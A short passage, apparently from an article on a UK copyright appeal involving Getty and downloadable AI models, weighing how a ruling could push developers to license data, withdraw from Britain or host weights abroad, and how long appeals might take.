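Developers of downloadable models would have to license their training data, stop offering the models in Britain, or keep the weights on foreign servers and sell access. The last option is easiest for large companies with their own cloud services. It would cause more trouble for small developers and for users who need to run a model on their own computers to keep data private. Copyright owners might negotiate from a stronger position with some developers, but other developers might avoid the ruling by changing how they deliver their models.

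The Court of Appeal often publishes its judgment within three months of a hearing, which would mean early 2027, though a difficult case can take longer. The losing side could then ask for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, which hears cases that raise a point of law of general public importance, as this one probably does. A further appeal could delay a final answer until 2028, when Getty's American claim is due to go to trial.
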